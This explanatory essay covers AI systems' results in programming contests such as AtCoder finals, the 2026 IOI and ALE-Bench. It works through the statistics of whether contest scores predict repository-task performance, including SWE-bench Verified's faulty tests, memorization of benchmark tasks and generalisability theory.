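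The medallists also compared 125 rejected programs from another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with 125 from people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the people did, and 25 fewer in implementation. Models in general did worst on problems whose solution depended on noticing something about the problem, as Backspace does in a small way, and better on those they could solve by combining well-known techniques. Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores came mostly from precise implementation and tools rather than from superior reasoning.

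The number of attempts changed the ratings considerably. At its medium reasoning setting, o4-mini's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the terminal, though they did not test this directly. With a terminal, a model can run its program on the examples in the problem statement, or compare its fast program's answers with those of a slow but reliable one on small inputs. These ratings of o4-mini span more than 900 points, so a rating is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts and which tools the model had.

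Another evaluation from June 2025, *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, appears more favourable to the models. It compared models' scores on past contests with the medal thresholds and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won five bronze medals and a silver at past IOIs. The two results are compatible because about half of IOI contestants receive a medal, so a bronze does not require solving the hardest problems. The problems had also been public before the test, so some solutions may have been in the model's training data.

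Models have since far surpassed the 2025 results. Google DeepMind reported a rating of 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, which implies about a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. Ficek and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of their LiveCodeBench Pro problems with a single attempt each. That figure covers all difficulties, so it doesn't show how many of the hard problems the model solved. Live contests later in 2026 provided a more demanding test.

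### Five out of five at AtCoder

OpenAI entered a system in both of AtCoder's 2026 finals as an exhibition match against the human finalists. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models had not been good enough for the algorithm final a year earlier. In 2026 the system solved all five problems in that final, including two, C and E, that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

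The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300. According to the article, two hours into the contest no human had solved more than one problem, and the system had failed several times on problems D and E. The system solved D after about three hours and E some time later.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In the team's tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour. He described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, without internet access but with a small scaffold that let it use more computation during the contest. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems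 six months earlier.

The competitive programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, pointed out that AtCoder's algorithm finals require a great deal of thought and relatively little code. This makes the result especially informative about the weakness that Zheng and colleagues found in the models they examined, which in 2025 were good at writing code but poor at finding the idea for a solution. A year later, a system beat the finalists in a contest that mainly rewards finding that idea. For the same reason, the contest is a poor guide to work in a large codebase, which often requires careful reading rather than a new idea. Psyho also observed that earlier systems found a solution quickly or not at all, whereas this one kept going for hours and eventually succeeded.

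### How much five problems can show

The ranking is a fact about that contest and can be established without statistics, but a prediction, such as how often the system would solve other problems of the same kind, requires them.

Suppose AtCoder could have drawn its five problems at random from a large population of possible final problems, and the system would solve a share p of that population. Its chance of solving all five is p⁵. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the value of p for which five successes would have a 2.5% chance:

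$$p^5 = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$$

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as about 48%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals, and the same calculation gives it a lower limit of about 74%. A system would need 72 successes in a row to push the limit above 95%.

A perfect score also sets no upper limit on a system's rating. If all five problems had a difficulty of 3000, a system rated 3000 would have a 3% chance of solving all of them, a system rated 3400 would have a 62% chance, and one rated 3800 would have a 95% chance. A perfect score would therefore be evidence against a rating of 3000 but would hardly help distinguish 3400 from 3800. Since a higher rating always makes a perfect score more likely, any finite estimate depends on what the evaluator assumed beforehand.

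The calculation holds only if the problems are independent random draws from one population, but contest organisers choose problems deliberately, for variety and difficulty. According to Psyho, two of these problems were exceptionally hard even for AtCoder, so the 48% lower limit may be too low for the site's ordinary problems. OpenAI's tests on earlier contests are further evidence of a high success rate, although those problems were already public. The calculation gives no limit for repository tasks, because the sample didn't include any.

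The evidence is stronger because the match was announced in advance. A company that tests a system privately can choose to publish only its successes, but a failure at AtCoder would have been public.

### NVIDIA's system at the 2026 Olympiad

AI systems have improved quickly at the IOI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2024 system placed in the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal. In 2025, OpenAI's system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants.

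The 2026 informatics Olympiad, held in Tashkent in August, had nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) names Xu Qiwen as the winner, with 498.27 points out of 600. An NVIDIA system worked on the same problems during the contest and scored 535.4. The gold medal threshold was 361.12.

Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, ran it under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. It was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run.

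The researchers specialised Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model, for programming contests. They collected 22,000 problems from two decades of competitions and from online programming sites, then trained the model to imitate worked solutions written by other models. For a smaller model, they added reinforcement learning, in which a program earned a reward of 1 if it received full credit and 0 otherwise. They lacked the resources to do this with the larger model.

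During a contest, the system repeats a procedure called GenCorrect up to five times for each problem:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the system discards any that don't compile.
2. The system sorts the remaining programs into groups by how similar their code is, and picks ten that differ from one another.
3. It submits these ten and receives a score for each subtask, a part of the problem with its own limits on the input.
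4. The model then receives a selection of earlier programs and the best scores so far, with an instruction to choose a subtask that still lacks full marks and write a better program for it.

Five rounds of ten submissions use up the 50 that the rules allow. For the live contest, the researchers increased the last round to 1,000 programs per problem and ran them on newly generated test inputs to choose the final ten. In total, the system could generate 1,800 programs for each problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest. It used up to 760 NVIDIA data-centre processors at once.

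The tests on the 2025 IOI problems separate the effects of training and search. With one program per problem, specialised training on solutions from one teacher model raised the large model's score from 273 to 304 points, far below the gold threshold of 438.3. Five rounds of GenCorrect then raised it to 502. The smaller model gained more from training, improving from 130 to 291, and GenCorrect raised it to 468. A company that gave the large model a task and took its first answer would be using something much weaker than the system that scored 502.

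The scoring rules also help such a system. A contestant's score for a problem is the sum of their best results on each subtask, even if those results come from different programs. If one program earns 40 points for handling small inputs and another earns 30 for a special case, the contestant scores 70. A software project can't combine partial programs this way, so someone has to write one that does the whole job.

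After the Olympiad, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the 2026 problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest was about three points behind Xu, the best human contestant. The system was therefore probably stronger than Xu on these problems, but a single run could have scored below Xu.

All the scores in the paper come from programming contests (the IOI and the ICPC) or contest problems (LiveCodeBench Pro). Ficek and colleagues say that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming. Testing whether specialised contest training helps or harms other work would require training experiments that measure performance on both.

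### Optimisation contests

Problems in the IOI and in AtCoder's algorithm final have exact answers, but AtCoder's heuristic contests set problems for which nobody can calculate the best answer in a reasonable time, and rank programs by how good their answers are. In one contest, programs had to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan a short route for them. There are around 10²⁰⁰ possibilities, so competitors write programs that search for a good route, then spend hours or weeks improving those programs. Heuristic contests resemble open-ended engineering more than other contests do, because competitors can always improve their programs further and have to decide what is worth trying.

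The Tokyo company Sakana AI worked with AtCoder to turn 40 of these problems into a benchmark called ALE-Bench. In Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, models that revised their programs for four hours scored near the middle of the human contestants. ALE-Agent, a scaffold that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro advice on common techniques and generated many candidate programs at once, reached the top 6.8%.

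Results varied widely from problem to problem. *ALE-Bench* (2025) reports performance scores on a scale similar to contest ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2446 and o4-mini-high scored 791 on the problem from the ninth AtCoder Heuristic Contest, but on the problem from the twelfth, Gemini scored 123 and o4-mini-high scored 2236. Because each contest sets only one problem, either model could have looked far superior depending on which contest was used.

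ALE-Agent also entered live contests, each with about a thousand human participants, and finished 154th in one and 21st in the next. Sakana AI attributes much of the agent's success to the number of solutions it can try. In four hours, a person might revise a program a dozen times, while the agent could make about 100 revisions and generate hundreds or thousands of candidates. It did less well in two-week contests, where people have time to experiment and think. It sometimes failed to fix its own bugs or kept refining parts of the program that barely affected the score. These weaknesses would also matter in engineering work.

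In December 2025, a newer version of ALE-Agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, at a total cost of about $1,300. Its rating across all its contests is a better guide to its ability than one win, and would have ranked it 66th among active competitors.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem the agent won on, had expected it to be difficult for language models because it seemed to require insight from experiments. The logs showed that the agent had won without that insight. It had tried a huge number of variations and found a version of simulated annealing that he had not anticipated. Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a worse answer to escape a dead end. Nochide still thought people were better at careful analysis. Yoichi Iwata, who runs the contests at AtCoder, was impressed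 that the agent had gone beyond the expected solution, since earlier versions had mostly done well by implementing expected methods thoroughly.

The annual heuristic finals show a similar improvement. In 2025, OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour contest but finished second after Psyho overtook it. Understanding AI reports that the organisers lengthened the 2026 contest to two days and chose a problem they hoped would favour people. OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho guessed that human competitors would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate. People's time advantage in longer contests has therefore shrunk, although two days is still much shorter than two weeks.

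Even in these contests, the problem statement defines a score, so contestants know what to optimise before they start work. The delivery company's developers would have to decide that themselves.

### From winning a contest to doing engineering work

AtCoder's organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each final. Understanding AI judged that people had probably had their last realistic chance of beating the top models in a programming contest, but that human programmers were not obsolete yet. The two claims are consistent because winning contests and working as a programmer require different abilities.

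The wins show that AI systems can solve very difficult algorithmic problems under contest rules better than the best human entrants. The problems were new, so recall of published solutions can't explain the wins. This is good evidence for one of the four claims that people base on contest scores, that the best systems can solve contest problems generally, though results varied on ALE-Bench, so the systems may not be equally strong in every format. A company that needs a better method for planning deliveries now has good reason to ask an AI system for one.

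Whether the same company would see this performance in everyday use depends partly on its budget. ALE-Agent cost $1,300 to run on one problem, whereas o4-mini-high cost about $0.10 per problem on LiveCodeBench Pro. The problems are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap shows how much spending can differ between two results that are both called competitive programming. Ficek and colleagues say that their own comparison held systems to the same time and submission limits but did not give them equal resources.

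Making more attempts also works especially well in contests because a program can score the results. GenCorrect can use 200 attempts because the official tests show which of its ten submissions gained points, and ALE-Agent can use thousands because it can calculate a score for each. If a model writes 200 versions of a change to a repository and all of them pass the existing tests, a maintainer still has to choose among them.

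Contests can include more of the difficulties of real-world software engineering. ISUCON, a Japanese competition, gives entrants a working web service to make as fast as possible. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026) explains the design of the 2026 service, a photo-sharing network that began on five servers with separate roles and had users in three regions of the world. The organisers placed no restrictions on AI and included many more elements than in previous years, on the assumption that entrants with AI tools would cope. Entrants have to understand existing code and work out how its parts affect one another, which the IOI and AtCoder finals don't require. Because entrants can use AI freely, the ranking measures how well they work with their tools and can't show what a model would achieve alone.

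## Whether models that do well on contests also do well on repository tasks

Few models enter live contests, but researchers test many on several benchmarks, so they can check whether the same models score highest on each. The same models usually do when the comparison includes models released over several years. Among current models with similar scores, contest results seem to predict performance on repository tasks much less reliably, though most of the studies are too small to establish how much less.

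### Rank correlations between benchmarks

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Researchers rank the models on each benchmark and compare the two orders. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. If no models tie,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on contest problems and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on repository tasks. Four of them have moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Some studies use Pearson's r, which has the same scale but measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line.

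Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks, sorted by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. How models rank on one benchmark therefore predicts how they rank on a benchmark from another category nearly as well as it does for one from the same category.

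This evidence doesn't seem to include contest problems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks that the group now combines into a single capability index. They include SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, but no set of programming-contest problems. The closest are Aider Polyglot, a set of coding exercises, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of contest mathematics problems. Epoch's correlations make it likely that contest scores also correlate with repository scores, but they don't measure that relationship.

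*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) comes closer to answering this question. It introduces DSR-Bench, which tests reasoning about data structures, a large part of what contests require. DSR-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.97 with LiveCodeBench across five models and 0.90 with SWE-bench across six. These correlations suggest that LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench also rank models similarly, but the samples are small. A third comparison, with a set of software optimisation tasks called GSO, gave 0.63 across four models. With only four models, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.

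OpenAI looked for the same link among its own models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Reasoning training had greatly improved the models' contest results, so OpenAI also tested them on SWE-bench Verified and on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks. The o1 model passed 63.92% of the Astra tasks at the first attempt, 3.03 points more than its predecessor, o1-preview. This gain is consistent with the link, but it amounts to about two tasks.

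### One main component

Correlations compare benchmarks two at a time, while principal component analysis looks for patterns in all of them at once. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a point, with its contest score on one axis and its repository score on the other. If the points form a long, thin cloud, a model's position along the length of the cloud describes it almost as well as the two scores do. The analysis finds this direction of greatest spread, called the first component, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on.

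If two benchmarks have the same spread and a positive correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation. A correlation of 0.7 gives 85%. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, each component accounts for 50%. With dozens of uncorrelated benchmarks of equal spread, each component would account for only a few percent.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. Its weights are all positive, so a model that is high on the component tends to do well on every benchmark. Aider Polyglot has a weight of 0.29, SWE-bench Verified 0.23, and a set of difficult science questions 0.30. LiveBench, a suite covering several subjects, also has a high weight, but the analysis uses only its overall score, so it doesn't show how models did on any one kind of problem. Many models lacked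 scores on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch filled these gaps with estimates based on the five most similar cases, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

The second component is only borderline significant but easy to interpret. Models that score high on it do better at operating computers and office tasks, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, which explains "Claudiness" in the title.

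*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong analyzing Epoch's data, sorted 27 benchmarks into four groups according to which models did well on them. SWE-bench Verified fell in a group with command-line work, office tasks and, oddly, chess puzzles. Contest mathematics fell in another, with science questions and a geography game. If programming contests resemble mathematics contests, this suggests that they measure something different from repository tasks. The evidence is weak, because a version of SWE-bench that gives models only a terminal fell in a third group. According to the post, many pairs of benchmarks also have few models in common, and the groups may not last.

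### One deep ability or many abilities raised together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so increasing that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers fund all the work.

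The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch sees the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

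If one underlying ability drives both contest and repository performance, a higher contest score suggests better engineering, however the developer achieved it. If many separate abilities are involved, contest scores predict repository performance only while developers keep working to improve both, and they could be badly misleading for a contest specialist like NVIDIA's Olympiad system. Benchmark scores look much the same under both explanations, so telling them apart requires training experiments.

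### Ten base models and their later scores

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. That further training is expensive, so a company wants to know in advance which base model will benefit most. To look for good predictors, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, compared the scores of ten public base models on short coding benchmarks with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished models built from them.

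| Benchmark taken by the base model | What it asks for | Rank correlation with later SWE-bench Verified score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoBench | Completing code with the help of other files in the repository | 0.830 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicting a program's output | 0.758 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solving contest problems | 0.455 | −0.24 to 0.84 |
| CRUXEval-I | Finding an input that gives a certain output | 0.394 | −0.31 to 0.82 |
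| MBPP | Writing short functions | 0.091 | −0.57 to 0.68 |
| HumanEval | Writing short functions | −0.394 | −0.82 to 0.31 |

Yu and colleagues give the correlations without intervals and describe them as indicative. The intervals in the table come from a standard approximation known as Fisher's transformation. For LiveCodeBench, the first step converts the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

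$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+0.455}{1-0.455} \approx 0.491$$

The standard error on this scale is 1/√(n − 3), which for ten models is 1/√7, or about 0.378. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.250 to 1.232, which converts back to correlations from −0.24 to 0.84. The method assumes that the models are a random sample, and it makes intervals for rank correlations slightly too narrow.

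The LiveCodeBench result is therefore compatible with a strong link, no link, or a weak negative one. If the correlation stayed at 0.455, it would take 19 models to raise the lower limit of its interval above zero. The intervals for LiveCodeBench and RepoBench overlap from 0.42 to 0.84, so RepoBench may not be the better predictor. HumanEval's negative correlation is no reason to think that being good at writing short functions makes a model worse at repository work.

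Even a precise result would answer a slightly different question from whether models that do well on contests also do well on repository tasks, because it compares base models' contest scores with the repository scores of their finished versions. Yu and colleagues ran six of the base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved nothing. The finished versions of those five scored between 38.8% and 80.6%. Different companies had trained them in different ways, so a base model's contest score had to predict the effect of training that had not yet happened. A finished model's contest score would probably be a better guide to its own repository score.

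The best predictors in the study were tests that Yu and colleagues built from repository work. They took sessions in which a strong model had solved a repository task, replayed each one, and found the first step after which the task's tests passed. They then measured how likely each base model was to produce that step, given everything before it. The results had a rank correlation of 0.964 with later SWE-bench Verified scores. The researchers designed their tests to predict these scores and tried several versions on the same ten models, so the correlation may be lower for other models. Still, it suggests that a base model's eventual success is largely predictable, and that LiveCodeBench does not measure some of what predicts it.

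### EDIT-Bench and its p-values

*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared finished models' results on its benchmark of developers' edit requests, some of which have faulty tests, with their results elsewhere. The Pearson correlation was 0.32 with SWE-bench and 0.24 with Aider Polyglot, each across 17 models. It was 0.11 across 30 models with the coding part of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

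A p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero. It follows from the correlation and the number of models, so readers can check it. The standard calculation uses

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

For SWE-bench, t is about 1.31 and the p-value is 0.21, which agrees with the reported 0.2. For Aider Polyglot, t is about 0.96 and the p-value is about 0.35, but Chi and colleagues report 0.06. With 17 models, a p-value of 0.06 would require a correlation of about 0.46. For Chatbot Arena, the calculated p-value is 0.56, but they report 0.01. Some of the published figures must be wrong or come from a test that the paper doesn't describe. If the correlations and model counts are right, none of the three correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the SWE-bench correlation runs from −0.19 to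 0.69.

Neither comparison is between a contest benchmark and a repository benchmark. Aider Polyglot is the closest to contests, and EDIT-Bench tests small edits, mostly in a single file. But the comparisons show that two benchmarks of practical work can also disagree. Chi and colleagues required each model to print the whole file again with the change made, and GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 mini partly because it got indentation wrong. A model can lose points that way and still be good at fixing issues with the tools in a scaffold. A low correlation between a contest and a repository benchmark might likewise reflect the format of one test more than any difference between algorithmic and engineering skill.

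### Old and new models together

Epoch's high correlations and the low ones from NVIDIA and EDIT-Bench can all be accurate, because a correlation depends on which models are compared as well as on the two tests.

Suppose three old models score 10, 20 and 30 on contest problems and 20, 10 and 20 on repository tasks, while three new models score 70, 80 and 90 on the contest problems and 70, 60 and 70 on the repository tasks. Within each generation, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is zero. Across all six models, it is 0.95, because the new models beat the old ones on both tests. That correlation helps someone decide whether to replace an old model, but not which of the three new ones to choose.

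Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks in its data depend on which models each one covers. Its scores for METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. If a benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

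Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from time, using 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and short Python functions. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. He then subtracted the score that each model's date predicted and repeated the component analysis on what was left. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Time therefore inflates the agreement, but much of it remains, since models that scored higher than their date predicted on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest. The five benchmarks include no repository tasks, so the agreement could be weaker there.

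The same effect works in reverse when someone compares only the leading models. If the relation between two abilities is a straight line with even scatter around it, narrowing the group changes the correlation from r to

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

where u is the spread of contest ability in the narrower group divided by its spread in the full one. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 if the spread halves and to 0.32 if it falls to a quarter. Statisticians call this range restriction. Contest skill would matter just as much to repository work as before, but the models would differ less in it, so other differences would account for more of the variation in their results.

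Yu and colleagues suspect something similar in their data. The ten base models scored between 67.2 and 86.0 on MBPP, while their finished versions scored between 38.8 and 80.6 on SWE-bench Verified. They argue that scores so close to the top can't be used to rank models that later differ by forty points. But even a ten-point range can be enough if the differences within it are real. The RepoBench scores were closer together, between 73.2 and 82.8, and had the highest correlation of the six, so this argument can't be the whole explanation.

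### Unreliable scores

Whether small differences are real is a matter of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. The rest comes from chance, such as a lucky attempt or a selection of tasks that happened to suit one model. If the chance errors on two tests are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

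where rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two tests. Suppose contest ability and repository ability have a true correlation of 0.8, the contest benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the repository benchmark 0.5. The expected correlation between the scores is 0.8 × √0.45, or about 0.54. Someone who saw only the 0.54 might blame the contest benchmark, although most of the loss comes from the criterion it is supposed to predict.

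A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for the top of a leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the task-by-task results of 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified using KR-20, a statistic that estimates reliability from how consistently the same systems do better across tasks.

| Systems compared | Reliability (KR-20) | Expected correlation with a contest score |
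|---|---|---|
| All 134 | 0.994 | 0.76 |
| Top 50 | 0.940 | 0.74 |
| Top 20 | 0.722 | 0.64 |
| Top 10 | 0.475 | 0.52 |

The last column again assumes a true correlation of 0.8 and a contest reliability of 0.9. In practice, range restriction would also lower the true correlation in the smaller groups. If the spread of contest ability in the top ten were half that in the full set, the two effects together would reduce the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.36.

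Reliability is so low at the top because the leading systems succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, which leaves 164 to separate them. The two leaders solved 396 each. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. With the same test, they found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has more than four times as many tasks and a much wider range of scores.

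KR-20 does not capture differences between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the leaderboard with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on the entry, a range of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points across the top thirty entries. Some of that range may reflect differences in teams' effort, since nobody assigned scaffolds to models at random. But a researcher who correlates contest scores with this leaderboard has to choose one entry per model, and that choice could easily change the order of the models.

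Unreliability probably explains less of the NVIDIA result. The best and worst finished models in that study scored more than forty points apart on SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark should have ranked them fairly consistently. If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for unreliability would raise LiveCodeBench's correlation only from 0.455 to 0.51. The small sample and the different training that each company added are better explanations.

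### The faults of SWE-bench Verified

A consistent criterion can still partly measure the wrong thing. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown.

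It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a model can fix the problem and still fail.
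- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the issue didn't request. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a pull request that fixed three issues. The model sees only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models tended to fail. They amount to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If models could pass those only by luck or memorization, the most a model could score through skill alone would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so luck or memorization may account for much of the remaining difference between them.

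OpenAI also found evidence that models had memorized some tasks. It had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task, over 15 turns, to test what they could recall. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their human-written fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the fix for a bug in how the web framework Django checks usernames. Memorization is especially useful when the tests are unfair. For example, one Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced that parameter.

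Liu and colleagues give evidence that faulty tests don't explain all of the results. Before any of the leading systems existed, human annotators estimated how long each task would take. They put 49% of the tasks that all of the top ten systems solved at under 15 minutes, but only 14% of the tasks that none of them solved. Difficulty therefore explains much of the pattern of success and failure. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that systems did better on older tasks, as they might if they were relying on memory, though they note that a task's age is only a rough measure of whether systems had been exposed to it.

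*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rescored 30 systems. The ranking changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the old and new orders. Both rankings were based on the same answers to the same tasks, so a contest benchmark with entirely different tasks could hardly be expected to correlate much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified.

The attenuation formula can estimate the true correlation from a low observed correlation with SWE-bench Verified only if errors on the two tests are independent. Errors from having to guess a function's name may come close to meeting this condition, but errors from memorization may not, since a company that trains on more public code is likely to collect more old contest solutions as well as more GitHub fixes. This would raise both of its model's scores, and the correlation between them could overstate the link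 between contest skill and repository skill.

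## What benchmarks covering several domains can show about generalisation

All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the same 12 Python projects as the original SWE-bench, so even without flaws it would mainly measure how well models repair those projects. Some benchmarks instead include tasks from several domains, such as web development, data analysis, operating systems and algorithms. A model that does well in all of them seems more likely to do well in an untested domain. How much more likely depends on how much the ranking of models changes between domains, and a method from educational testing can estimate this.

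### Generalisability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalisability theory in 1963. It splits the variance of scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts with different causes. For a suite of coding tasks, three parts affect the ranking of models:

- **Model variance, V_m**, comes from differences in models' average ability across all domains.
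- **Model-by-domain variance, V_md**, comes from models being better or worse in a particular domain than their average ability would suggest.
- **Residual variance, V_e**, comes from everything else, such as a lucky attempt or a single task that happens to suit one model.

Suppose model A scores 70 on contest problems and 50 on web tasks, while model B scores 60 and 40. The web tasks are harder, but A leads by ten points in both domains, so there is no model-by-domain variance. If B had scored 60 on the web tasks instead, both models would average 60, and all the differences between them would be model-by-domain variance.

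The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from V_m:

$$G = \frac{V_m}{V_m + \dfrac{V_{md}}{n_d} + \dfrac{V_e}{n_d \times n_t}}$$

Here n_d is the number of domains and n_t is the number of tasks in each. The coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between two suites of the same size if separate teams drew their domains and tasks at random from the same wide range.

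Suppose that V_m is 4, V_md is 2 and V_e is 20.

| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks in one domain | 4 / (4 + 2 + 0.1) | 0.66 |
| Unlimited tasks in one domain | 4 / (4 + 2) | 0.67 |
| 100 tasks in each of two domains | 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.1) | 0.78 |
| 40 tasks in each of five domains | 4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.1) | 0.89 |
| 34 tasks spread over five domains | 4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.59) | 0.80 |

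With these values, adding contest problems could not raise the coefficient above 0.67, because it reduces only the residual part. The suite in the last row is the same size as FrontierSWE, whose tasks fall into five categories, according to Berndt and colleagues. Such a small suite could still generalise better than 200 problems from one domain. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that when some of a benchmark's AI judges favour certain systems, adding judges helps but adding tasks doesn't.

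The coefficient also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity tests, explains that researchers must decide whether to treat each source of variation as random or fixed. Someone who cares only about contest problems would treat the domain as fixed, so a model's special talent for contests would count as part of the ability being measured. V_md then moves into the numerator, and the coefficient for the 200 contest problems is (4 + 2)/(4 + 2 + 0.1), or 0.98. The same scores can therefore measure contest programming very well but programming across domains only moderately well.

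### Domains that resemble each other

The calculation applies only to domains like those in the sample. In generalisability theory, this range of domains is the universe of admissible observations. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* defines that universe as everything the decision-maker would accept as a substitute for the observation they have. A suite of web, data and algorithm tasks might support a conclusion about mobile apps, but not about software that controls a medical device. Benchmark designers also don't choose domains at random, and they have good reason to prefer those whose tasks are easy to collect and mark.

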